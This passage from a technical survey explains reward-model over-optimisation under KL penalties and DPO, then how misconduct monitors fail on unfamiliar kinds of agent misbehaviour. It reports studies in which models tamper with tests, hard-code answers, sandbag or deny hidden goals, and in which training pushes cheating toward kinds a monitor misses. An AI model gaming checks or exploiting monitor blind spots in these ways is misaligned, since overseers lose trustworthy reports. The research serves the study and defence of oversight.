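Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy score is the gold score plus such noise, responses with higher proxy scores also have higher gold scores on average. When the gold score and the noise have equal variances, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. This noise produces the optimizer's curse, so the policy does worse than its proxy score predicts, but it still improves. For the gold score to fall, the errors must behave differently among the responses with the highest proxy scores, as they do for the rare response in the example.

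The shape of the curve therefore depends on which responses the reward model gets wrong. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that overrating every response by the same amount never changes which one best-of-$n$ picks. The paper also cites an analysis in which true quality may rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Recent systems still show the classic pattern. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. In a run on medical questions, the gold score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

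Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much improvement a given amount of ranking data can support. In their theory, the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. Ranking $M$ pairs involves at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about any other. The most a policy can do is choose the best response that annotators have seen, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with their number. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $K$ is the KL the policy may use, the gain over the reference policy is at most roughly

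$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln M\}}.$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the data's part of this limit by only about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further drift brings no benefit that the data could support and gives the policy more room to find errors.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, training on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and found the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although $\ln M$ fitted almost as well. All the test responses were new to the proxies, so real reward models do generalise beyond the ranked responses, contrary to the theory's assumption. Even so, the benefit of more data grew about as slowly as the theory predicts.

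### What the KL penalty limits

A small KL divergence from the reference policy limits the damage that any reward model can do. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average can't change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, by Pinsker's inequality. A KL of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit reaches 1, which is the whole range of quality, so it guarantees nothing. Trained policies often go far beyond that. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) reports on two models trained to summarise posts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drifted 45 and 69 nats from their reference policies.

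A policy can change a lot even when its reported KL is small. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL at step 45 was only 0.00725. If that figure covered whole responses, accuracy could have fallen by only about 6 points, apart from sampling noise. It is more likely a per-token average, which training software often reports, and the KL over a 300-token answer would then be about 2.2 nats. By the end of the run, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon.

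KL is an average of logarithms, so it increases only slightly when a policy makes a very rare response common. Best-of-$n$ sampling is an example. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that its KL is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. The true KL can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely responses, for instance, it never exceeds 0.69, however large $n$ is. The table compares the upper bound with the chance that $n$ samples include a kind of response that the reference policy writes once in a thousand times.

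| $n$ | KL is at most | Chance of a one-in-a-thousand response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 1% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | over 99.9% |

Suppose a policy produces a certain kind of response about once in 1,000 samples. If the reward model gives that kind of response its highest score, best-of-1,000 sampling returns it about 63% of the time. A dataset of 5,000 ranked pairs from the same policy would contain only about ten examples of it, so a serious error in how the reward model scores it could easily go unnoticed.

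Best-of-$n$ can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, a safeguard that reinforcement learning lacks. A trained policy with the same KL divergence from the reference policy as best-of-1,000, 5.9 nats, could devote half its output to a response that the reference policy writes once in half a million times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on best-of-1,000 responses is at most 32 times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For this trained policy, the same bound is about 365 times. Song and colleagues note that, at a fixed KL, the worst-case amplification of errors can be exponential.

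A penalty on the average probability ratio, instead of its logarithm, would be much larger for rare responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use such a penalty in a pessimistic selection method. They prove that best-of-$n$ over-optimises in some cases once $n$ is large enough, while their method stops getting worse beyond a point set by the strength of the penalty. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while their method's accuracy levelled off. However, every method still depends on coverage. If $C$ is the average ratio for a good policy and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error, then any method falls short of that policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ in some cases.

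The KL penalty can fail more badly if very large errors aren't rare enough. If one response in a million gets a score 1,000 points too high, a policy that devotes 1% of its output to such responses gains 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If one response in a hundred million is overrated by 10,000 points, the same 1% gains 100 points with a divergence of about 0.13 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with such heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. If errors become rare fast enough as they get larger, weakening the penalty keeps improving the best policy. The reward models measured in the paper seemed to have errors of this safer kind, though the result doesn't cover more moderate over-optimisation.

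In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early. Runs with different penalties had about the same gold score at the same KL, so the penalty changed how far the policy moved along the curve of gold score against KL but did not raise the curve. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Training directly on ranked pairs

DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also describes how often GPT-4 prefers a DPO policy's responses as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grows.

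Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage for a performance guarantee, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Global coverage means that no policy makes any response more than some fixed number of times as likely as the reference policy does, so the reference policy must give every possible response a reasonable probability. Local coverage sets the same limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

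The methods differ because they evaluate the policy on different responses. Reinforcement learning samples from the policy during training, so a response that the reference policy would almost never generate incurs a large penalty as soon as the policy starts to generate it. DPO uses only the ranked pairs, so its training loss does not depend directly on any other responses.

A simple version of their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and annotators like A and B equally. DPO's loss depends only on how much the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. A policy that writes A and B 50% of the time each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that writes each of them 5% of the time and C the remaining 90%. A KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that writes C. If the reference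 policy wrote C once in 100,000 times, the penalty for writing it 90% of the time would be about 10 nats, or 1.0 points of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. With a reward model that gives scores between 0 and 1, the policy could gain at most 0.9 points from that change, which is less than the penalty.

Song and colleagues prove the result under the stricter condition that the rewards implied by the DPO policy are nearly correct for A and B. At $\beta = 0.1$, C can still make up 63% of the output when both implied rewards are off by just 0.1.

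The guarantee for reinforcement learning is weaker than it may sound. If learned scores lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the theorem allows the policy to drift up to 20 nats, and the coverage coefficient within that distance can be enormous. An experiment by Song and colleagues shows the practical difference between the methods more clearly. They added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on the policy's own responses, which required no new labels. In the smaller of two summarisers, this reduced the KL from 45 to 27 nats and raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 42% to 46%. The larger one's win rate rose from 44% to 51%.

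Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that the counterexample shows that a bad policy fits the data, without showing that DPO would choose it. They then prove that DPO can make a policy worse even with perfect coverage. Their example has a best, a middle and a worst response, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference policy writes each a third of the time. The policy has only one adjustable number, $\theta$, which sets the probabilities in the proportions

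$$\text{best} : \text{middle} : \text{worst} = e^{-\theta} : e^{\theta} : 1.$$

Raising the probability of the middle response therefore always lowers that of the best one. If almost all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst, DPO raises $\theta$ to about $1/\beta$ to match annotators' preference for the middle response. With $\beta = 2$, the best response falls from 33% to 19% of the output, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.88. Unlimited data doesn't help as long as the mix of comparisons stays the same. A separate reward model that could represent all three rewards would learn the right order from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then lower $\theta$.

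A language model has billions of parameters, so it is much less constrained than this policy. But it has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Global coverage is therefore necessary for DPO's guarantee, but not sufficient when the policy has limited flexibility.

### Fresh responses and fresh labels

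Developers can also keep collecting rankings as the policy changes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues that a fixed dataset can't cover the huge space of responses evenly, and shows that repeated rounds of labelling improve on ordinary DPO.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why repeated rounds of on-policy DPO help. In each round, annotators rank responses from the current policy, and developers update the policy before the next round. Suppose the reference policy writes an excellent kind of response 1% of the time. Only 2% of ranked pairs include it. If the first round raises its share to 10%, it appears in 19% of pairs in the next batch, and at a share of 50% it appears in 75%. Each batch therefore provides more information about the excellent responses.

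In their theory, the number of rankings needed to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ with fresh batches, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for any method that uses only the reference policy's responses. Making the error ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ but multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ by 100. The batches must be large enough for the first update to go in the right direction. The analysis also assumes that a response's value depends on known features in a simple way and that annotators' choices reflect the true reward. The researchers show that a carefully designed set of responses can achieve the same in two rounds, so the advantage comes from choosing informative responses, which needn't all come from the current policy.

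Real annotators and reward models are less reliable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each further round helps less.

Fresh batches also can't teach a reward model about good responses that the policy has stopped writing. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can stop writing them even when the reward is exactly right. The paper studies REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that most current methods build on. On average, REINFORCE pushes each response up in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average reward. Suppose that a policy writes the best response 10% of the time, a nearly as good one 80% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. The average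 reward is 0.82. The push is $0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.018$ for the best response and $0.8 \times 0.08 = 0.064$ for the nearly as good one. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the best response becomes less likely even as the average reward rises.

The researchers call this coverage collapse. They construct a case in which the model initially writes the best response at least one time in six, but that response then becomes so rare that recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit a large improvement also permits the collapse. To prevent it, they repeatedly reset the reference policy to the latest policy and apply a strong penalty each time. This keeps each step short enough to preserve coverage, while many steps together can still move the policy far from the original model.

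Moving a policy far from its starting point is dangerous when the reward is learned, even if each round of training moves it only a little. If each round reaches its optimum against the same reward model, the scores in the exponents add up, so five rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.02$. In the example with the rare, confident response, the first round raises true quality from 0.74 to 0.82, but by the fifth it has fallen to 0.47. Resets help a policy find whatever responses the reward model scores highly, so developers who use them with a learned reward need to collect new labels as the policy changes.

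Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date with the policy without new labels. Their reward model, R2M, takes as input both the text of a response and the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes that response. After each step of policy training, they also update the small part of R2M that combines these inputs. Compared with ordinary training, this method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a chat benchmark and by 6.3 points on summaries.

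The updates, however, use the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. In the three-response example, the confident response would win, and the update would strengthen the mistake. The hidden states may well help R2M detect qualities that human labels have already trained it to reward, since the researchers found that responses with the same label had more similar hidden states. But they contain no new human judgment about a kind of response that nobody has ranked.

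### A judge that stayed accurate

A fixed evaluator doesn't always fail as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on competition mathematics. The reward was the probability that each answer was correct, as estimated by a larger model acting as judge. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers written by four other models, then froze it. They could then check every reward against an answer key that the judge had no access to.

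Over 100 training steps and 25,600 responses, the judge's average reward stayed between 4 and 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap did not widen. The judge's calibration error was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge that took its score directly from the same underlying model's next-token probability. On a standard test of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

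This is good evidence that an evaluator can transfer to an unseen policy's responses, but several features of this case made that easier. Whether a final answer is correct is a narrow question, and the judge can partly settle it by checking the work, whereas a judge of helpfulness has nothing comparable to check. The judge had about 26 billion parameters and the policy 1.7 billion, so the policy was unlikely to write a solution that the judge couldn't follow. Training was also short. The solutions became about a quarter longer, but this also happened when the policy was trained against the answer key, so the policy probably didn't adopt a new style that only the judge scored highly.

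Calibration may not be what prevented over-optimisation, because the policy trained against the less calibrated judge didn't over-optimise either. That judge's rewards stayed 9 to 13 points below the truth. Its policy reached 75.5%, and the difference from the calibrated judge's policy could be due to chance. The experiment had only one run of 100 steps per reward, so it can't show whether longer training would have caused over-optimisation with either judge. The legal model in *Better Call Reward* lost accuracy within 45 steps, so a short run can expose a weak reward, but it may not reveal the flaws in a stronger one.

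The calibrated judge did worse in a second experiment, for which Agnihotri and Kapoor used only problems that the original policy mostly failed. On average, it gave answers a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, though this difference could also be due to chance. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit it. The overestimate came from applying the original calibration to harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

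## Monitors and kinds of misconduct absent from their training examples

A trained monitor's log is the set of runs it learned from, each labelled as honest or misconduct. If none of those runs shows an agent deleting a test that exposes a bug in its code, the log contains no direct evidence about how suspicious such a deletion is.

Suppose the support desk hands its queries to an AI agent. The labelled runs contain two kinds of misconduct: closing complaints unread and inventing company policies. The agent then stops telling customers when they are owed a refund. Whether a monitor detects this depends on how the monitor works.

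### Three designs

A classifier trained on honest runs and known misconduct will flag the missing refunds only if those runs resemble the known misconduct more than honest work. It therefore relies on smoothness across actions, as reward models do. Some classifiers use the text of a run, while others, called activation probes, use the numbers inside the agent's network as it works.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of misconduct. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines normal behavior using a "trusted set" of cases in which the developers know that the model behaved normally. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), the researchers fitted detectors to the distribution of a model's activations on trusted prompts.

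The design assumes that misconduct looks unusual and honest behaviour doesn't. The desk's first call-back would violate this assumption because it is honest but unlike anything in the trusted set. The missing refunds could also violate it, because misconduct that only omits a step may look normal. If honest runs take eight steps on average, with a standard deviation of two, a typical run that skips one step is only half a standard deviation below the average. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that omissions are hard to detect for this reason. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that older anomaly detectors also missed differences in meaning between agents' runs.

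A language model can monitor runs using a written description of what to flag, without any labelled runs. Developers can add "withholding money that a customer is owed" to the description as soon as they think of it. If they don't think of it, the description must be general enough to include it. The model must also recognise the misconduct from the record, which for a missing refund means working out that the customer was owed one.

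Researchers usually measure monitors by their AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Structural Baselines* cites a test in which language models looked for runs where an agent had wrongly reported success. No combination of the five models and five prompting strategies had an AUC above 0.65.

### Why one miss rate is not enough

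A monitor's miss rate is the share of misconduct that it fails to flag. Suppose it misses 5% of the kinds in its training examples and 60% of new kinds. If new kinds make up a share $s$ of the agent's misconduct, the overall miss rate is

$$0.05\,(1-s) + 0.60\,s.$$

For the same monitor, the overall miss rate is 10.5% when new kinds of misconduct are a tenth of cases and 32.5% when they are half. That share, $s$, depends on the agent's behaviour, so a miss rate measured on one agent may not hold for another, or for the same agent after more training.

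An ordinary test draws its examples from the same collection as the training data, so $s$ is close to zero. To estimate the 60%, researchers have to leave a whole kind of misconduct out of training and then test the monitor on it, which they can do only for kinds that somebody has thought of.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a low miss rate either. If a monitor checks a million honest steps a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day, so operators often need a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs with a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% with one that limited false flags to 1%.

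### Labelling attempts or successes

A monitor can also fail on behaviour that its log contains, if the labels treat that behaviour as acceptable. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs in which a small language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote programs and tried to make them pass visible tests. The prompts permitted shortcuts. The model could tamper with the tests, hard-code the expected outputs, or special-case the visible inputs by adding branches for them to otherwise general code. A second set of tests, hidden from the model, showed whether the program really worked.

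Each run has two labels. The attempt label marks any run that contains a shortcut. The success label also requires the shortcut to work, meaning the program passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. If the model deletes one failing test but another still fails, the run counts as misconduct under the attempt label only.

On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on the success label detected successful cheating with AUCs of 0.88 to 0.99. But only 333 of the 2,478 attempts to cheat on these problems succeeded, and the same monitors had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 on all attempts together. An AUC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, since it means the monitor scored an honest run as more suspicious than a cheating run on the same problem 87% of the time. Training on the attempt label raised the AUCs on all attempts to between 0.96 and 0.998.

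To check that the labels caused this, Jiang and colleagues trained monitors only on problems with editable tests and gave each monitor 294 examples of misconduct. They then measured how well the monitors separated failed attempts to cheat from honest failures. One monitor read the model's activations as the model wrote. For the other, they ran the model again on the finished files, asked it whether it had responded truthfully, and used its activations at the answer.

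| Failed attempts in the training data | AUC, reading during writing | AUC, asking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as misconduct | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Left out | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Labelled as acceptable | 0.47 | 0.16 |

When the training data contained no failed attempts, the monitors did little better than chance, even though the data included 294 successful versions of similar cheating. Labelling the failed attempts as acceptable made both monitors even worse.

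The success label depends on whether the model cheated and whether the cheating worked, so a monitor can reduce its training error by learning signs that a program will pass. A probe trained only to predict passing also ranked failed cheating attempts below honest failures, which suggests that the failed attempts show fewer of these signs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this is only part of the explanation.

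The label mattered less on problems where the model couldn't edit the tests. There, training on attempts improved the AUC for failed attempts by 0.05 to 0.15 for most monitors, and some reached about 0.99 with either label. One likely reason is that most cheating on these problems succeeded, so the success label still provided about 12,000 examples of misconduct.

### Leaving out a whole kind of misconduct

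Jiang and colleagues also retrained one of their monitors several times, each time removing one kind of cheating from the training examples.

| Kind of cheating | AUC with all kinds in training | AUC with this kind left out |
|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | 0.968 | 0.764 |
| Hard-coding | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| Special-casing | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Hard-coding and special-casing both put the expected answers into the program, so training a monitor on one is nearly the same as training it on the other. Tampering changes the test file instead, which almost none of the remaining examples involved. When examples of tampering were left out of training, the chance that the monitor rated an honest run as more suspicious than a tampering one rose from about 3% to 24%. Leaving out a kind of misconduct therefore matters much less when the log contains a similar kind.

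Small differences in design also affect how well a monitor works on cases unlike its training examples. One version of the monitor averages the eight most suspicious tokens in the model's output, while another learns how much weight to give each token. After training almost entirely on test tampering, the first had an AUC of 0.96 on the other kinds of cheating and the second 0.67. On a different set of programming tasks, with code from a different model, the first had an AUC of 0.63 and the second 0.92. The researchers had chosen the first version because it did best in cross-validation on familiar kinds of cheating, but that result did not predict its poor performance on the new tasks.

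In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), training a small language model on safety and permission violations in code cut its miss rate on them from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of good cases. Training it on sycophancy and bias instead gave a low miss rate on almost every kind of misconduct, but that monitor also flagged between 64% and 93% of good cases. Flagging 93% of all cases at random would miss only 7% of misconduct, so the miss rate alone can't show whether training transferred to new kinds of misconduct.

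Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found more useful transfer. They trained language models to recognise conversations in which a user wanted help with a cyberattack, then asked them whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. This training gave 75% of the improvement from training directly on agent runs. Training on requests about chemical weapons or on film reviews transferred less. When the researchers had some labelled agent runs, adding cyberattack data still helped, even when they added 14 times as much of it.

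### Describing the misconduct in words

A monitor that follows a written description should depend less on having seen each kind of misconduct. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model whose prompt included examples of several kinds of rogue behaviour. Removing the examples of one kind lowered its early-detection score of 0.59 by an average of 0.02. A detector based on fixed text patterns started at 0.26 and dropped by an average of 0.07; the largest drop, 0.14, was for attacks through software suppliers. The two average drops aren't strictly comparable, because the fixed patterns had no training examples to remove.

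*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test. It combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking, behaviour that satisfies a test or score without doing the intended task. Six language models judged about 5,000 cases from six of these datasets, with no extra training and one general instruction to look for reward hacking.

The best model had an AUC of 0.962, but accuracy varied by kind of misconduct. The four stronger models with complete results were right in 98–100% of cases of tampering with the scoring code. They were right in only 54–72% of cases of interfering with the surrounding software, such as changing a timeout, though there were at most 43 such cases.

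Those four models were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long runs with tools. The share of misconduct they caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points. Accuracy fell less because it also counts the honest runs that the models correctly did not flag. The two datasets differ from the others in length, format and mix of behaviour, so the cause of these drops is unclear.

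Quan and colleagues then trained a smaller model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, holding out each dataset in turn. Training raised its average AUC from 0.859 to 0.895. The AUC improved on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on *School of Reward Hacks*. The model also became much more confident in some of its errors, and the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct label fell from about 58% to 25%.

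This test is probably easier than one on a new kind of misconduct, because it leaves out a source of data and the same kind of misconduct often appears in several sources. Changing the format alone undid the benefit of training. A model trained on free-form responses scored 0.997 on other free-form responses but 0.445 on multiple-choice ones, where the untrained model scored 0.587.

Training can weaken the main advantage of a written description, which is that developers can change it. Martin and Roger found that a model trained to flag cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, although its instructions covered only cyberattacks. When they asked instead whether the user was French, the model still answered yes for the harmful conversations it had learned to flag, though it had answered correctly before training. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed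 both problems, with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

### Probes on unseen misconduct

Probes usually do worse on unfamiliar data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The best kind had an average AUC of 0.918 on the seven left-out datasets that contained both good and bad examples, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across left-out datasets and about 0.01 across random splits of familiar data. The choice of dataset affected the result far more than the design of the probe did.

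Adding more honest runs to a monitor's training data doesn't seem to make up for missing kinds of misconduct. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested probes trained on one to ten bad examples. Training with hundreds or thousands of good examples, rather than equal numbers of good and bad, raised the AUC by about 0.05 on spam emails and on dishonest answers. But when the email probes were tested on text messages, the AUC rose by only 0.012, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by three percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that the method may not work for new and complex misconduct.

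Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence, in *Telling FIBS*, that probes can detect kinds of misconduct absent from their training data. Their training set has 163,016 conversations from 28 families, and half of the conversations contain a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on agents that secretly carried out a harmful task alongside the one the user had requested. The training data contained no runs from these tests, yet the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' results kept improving with more training data, up to the full size of the set.

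The method makes an unfamiliar action look more familiar to the probe. After each step, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in "Yes" or "No" as the answer, and compare the probe's scores for the two. Even when the sabotage is of a new kind, answering "No" is a false denial, which the probe has learned to recognise. Marginalised IPS can similarly evaluate a new action by using a description that the action shares with logged ones.

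This works only if the agent's activations reflect that it did something the user didn't request. They probably did in these tests, because the agents were explicitly instructed to carry out the hidden task. On the second benchmark, the researchers also used a more specific question about a "hidden side task", because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs. Developers who don't know what misconduct to expect may find it harder to choose a good question.

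Another test measured how well the probes detected a model's false denials of a hidden goal from its training. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and only 0.63 for the last, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. The researchers suspect that this model didn't represent itself as having the goal. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93.

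### Using a monitor's verdict in training

So far, the monitor's score has had no effect on the agent. If developers use it to penalise the agent during training, the share of new kinds of misconduct tends to grow. This is the same over-optimisation that happens with a reward model. Suppose the earlier monitor, which misses 5% of known kinds and 60% of new ones, faces 900 known cases and 100 new ones. It misses 45 of the known cases and 60 of the new ones, or 10.5% overall. If training removes everything the monitor flags and the remaining behaviour becomes more common in proportion, new kinds then make up 57% of misconduct and the miss rate rises to 36%. After a second round, new kinds make up 94% and the miss rate is 57%.

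*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared real monitors with simulated ones while training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on a programming task. The simulated monitors gave correct verdicts except for a fixed share of random errors. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

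The rewards in the task help to explain this. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points, and a flag deducts 3. If the monitor flags 90% of cheats at random, cheating earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns more, about 1.25 after allowing for failures and false alarms. But if the 10% of cheats that a monitor misses are all the cheats of one kind, that kind earns 3.5 every time, and training will favour it.

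Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which real monitor would work. Four language models did about equally well as judges on a fixed test, but the policy solved 19.4% of problems after training against the strongest of them and 12.7% after training against the judge used in most of the experiments. That judge's accuracy fell by 43% over three training runs. Three other judges not used in those runs also became 30–34% less accurate on the same responses. A second monitor kept in reserve may therefore be a less independent check than a developer expects.

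On another task, writing short biographies, the reward encouraged the model to invent facts. A probe caught 68% of bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged as the model learned.

Developers can drop flagged responses from training instead of penalising them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. On the programming task, penalties made the probe score the same text lower when it read the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. Screening avoided this drop, although the model still learned to cheat in some runs. Screening did not help with language-model judges. Larger and more frequent penalties were associated with less cheating (a correlation of −0.65), but also with a greater drop in the probe's scores.

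Jiang and colleagues had much better results with their own monitor. Without a penalty, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. With a strong penalty, this fell to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. The monitor remained accurate as the policy changed, with an AUC of 0.98 late in a 360-step run. A detector based on word frequencies started almost as well, at 0.96, but fell to 0.14 by step 240.

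An accurate monitor can still fail to prevent cheating if the penalty is too small. In one set of runs with a weak penalty, the monitor's AUC was about 1.00, yet 95% of passing solutions were cheats. A flagged cheat still earned about 0.56 points, while a failed attempt earned about −0.08. Some of the training problems had faulty tests that no honest program could pass, so cheating earned the most points on those problems even when the monitor caught it.

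The monitors in the two studies had different kinds of training data. Wong and colleagues' ordinary probes were trained on other kinds of data than cheating on the task itself. When they instead trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs of the same task, it suppressed cheating in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on more than 10,000 examples of the same model hard-coding and special-casing its answers, which were also the ways it could cheat during reinforcement learning. Their result shows that a monitor can stay accurate under training pressure when its training examples cover the kinds of misconduct available to the policy, but they didn't test what would happen if the policy found a new kind.

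## Recognising unfamiliar actions and getting them judged

A wrong score for an unfamiliar action does less harm if it comes with a warning. The support desk's analyst can tell that call-backs are unfamiliar by searching the log and finding none. This search doesn't help with a language model, because nearly every long response is a string nobody has written before. Developers therefore look for numerical signs that an evaluator is scoring a response outside the range of its data.

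### Warnings from scores and distances

The cheapest sign uses only the evaluator's scores. LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score, which researchers use to find inputs unlike a classifier's training data. For two responses with reward scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, it is

$$E = -\ln\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big).$$

Low scores give a high energy, which counts as a sign of unfamiliar text. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.3, while scores of −1 and −2 give 0.7. On the translated summaries described earlier, the AUC for detecting unfamiliar text was 0.73 for responses, 0.63 for prompts and 0.77 when both were unfamiliar. The energy score is a weak warning, because at a threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified about 71% of the other when only the prompts or only the summaries were in a foreign language.

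Adding 3 to both scores lowers the energy by 3 but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the energy depends on the one part of the score that ranked pairs don't determine. The energy also can't separate unfamiliar responses from familiar bad ones. A policy trained against the reward model learns to produce responses that score highly, so responses that exploit the model's errors would have low energy and look familiar.

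Other methods measure how far a response is from the training data, using the language model's internal representation of it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes one with a simple formula. If $z$ is the representation of a prompt and response, the uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top,$$

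where the sum runs over the ranked pairs and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose $z$ has two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the responses in each of 99 pairs differ by one unit in the first feature and never in the second. A response with only the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one with only the second has an uncertainty of 1. But the formula can only react to differences that the features record. If they describe a call-back and troubleshooting identically, as the desk's two features did, a call-back gets the same low uncertainty as an action the desk has taken thousands of times.

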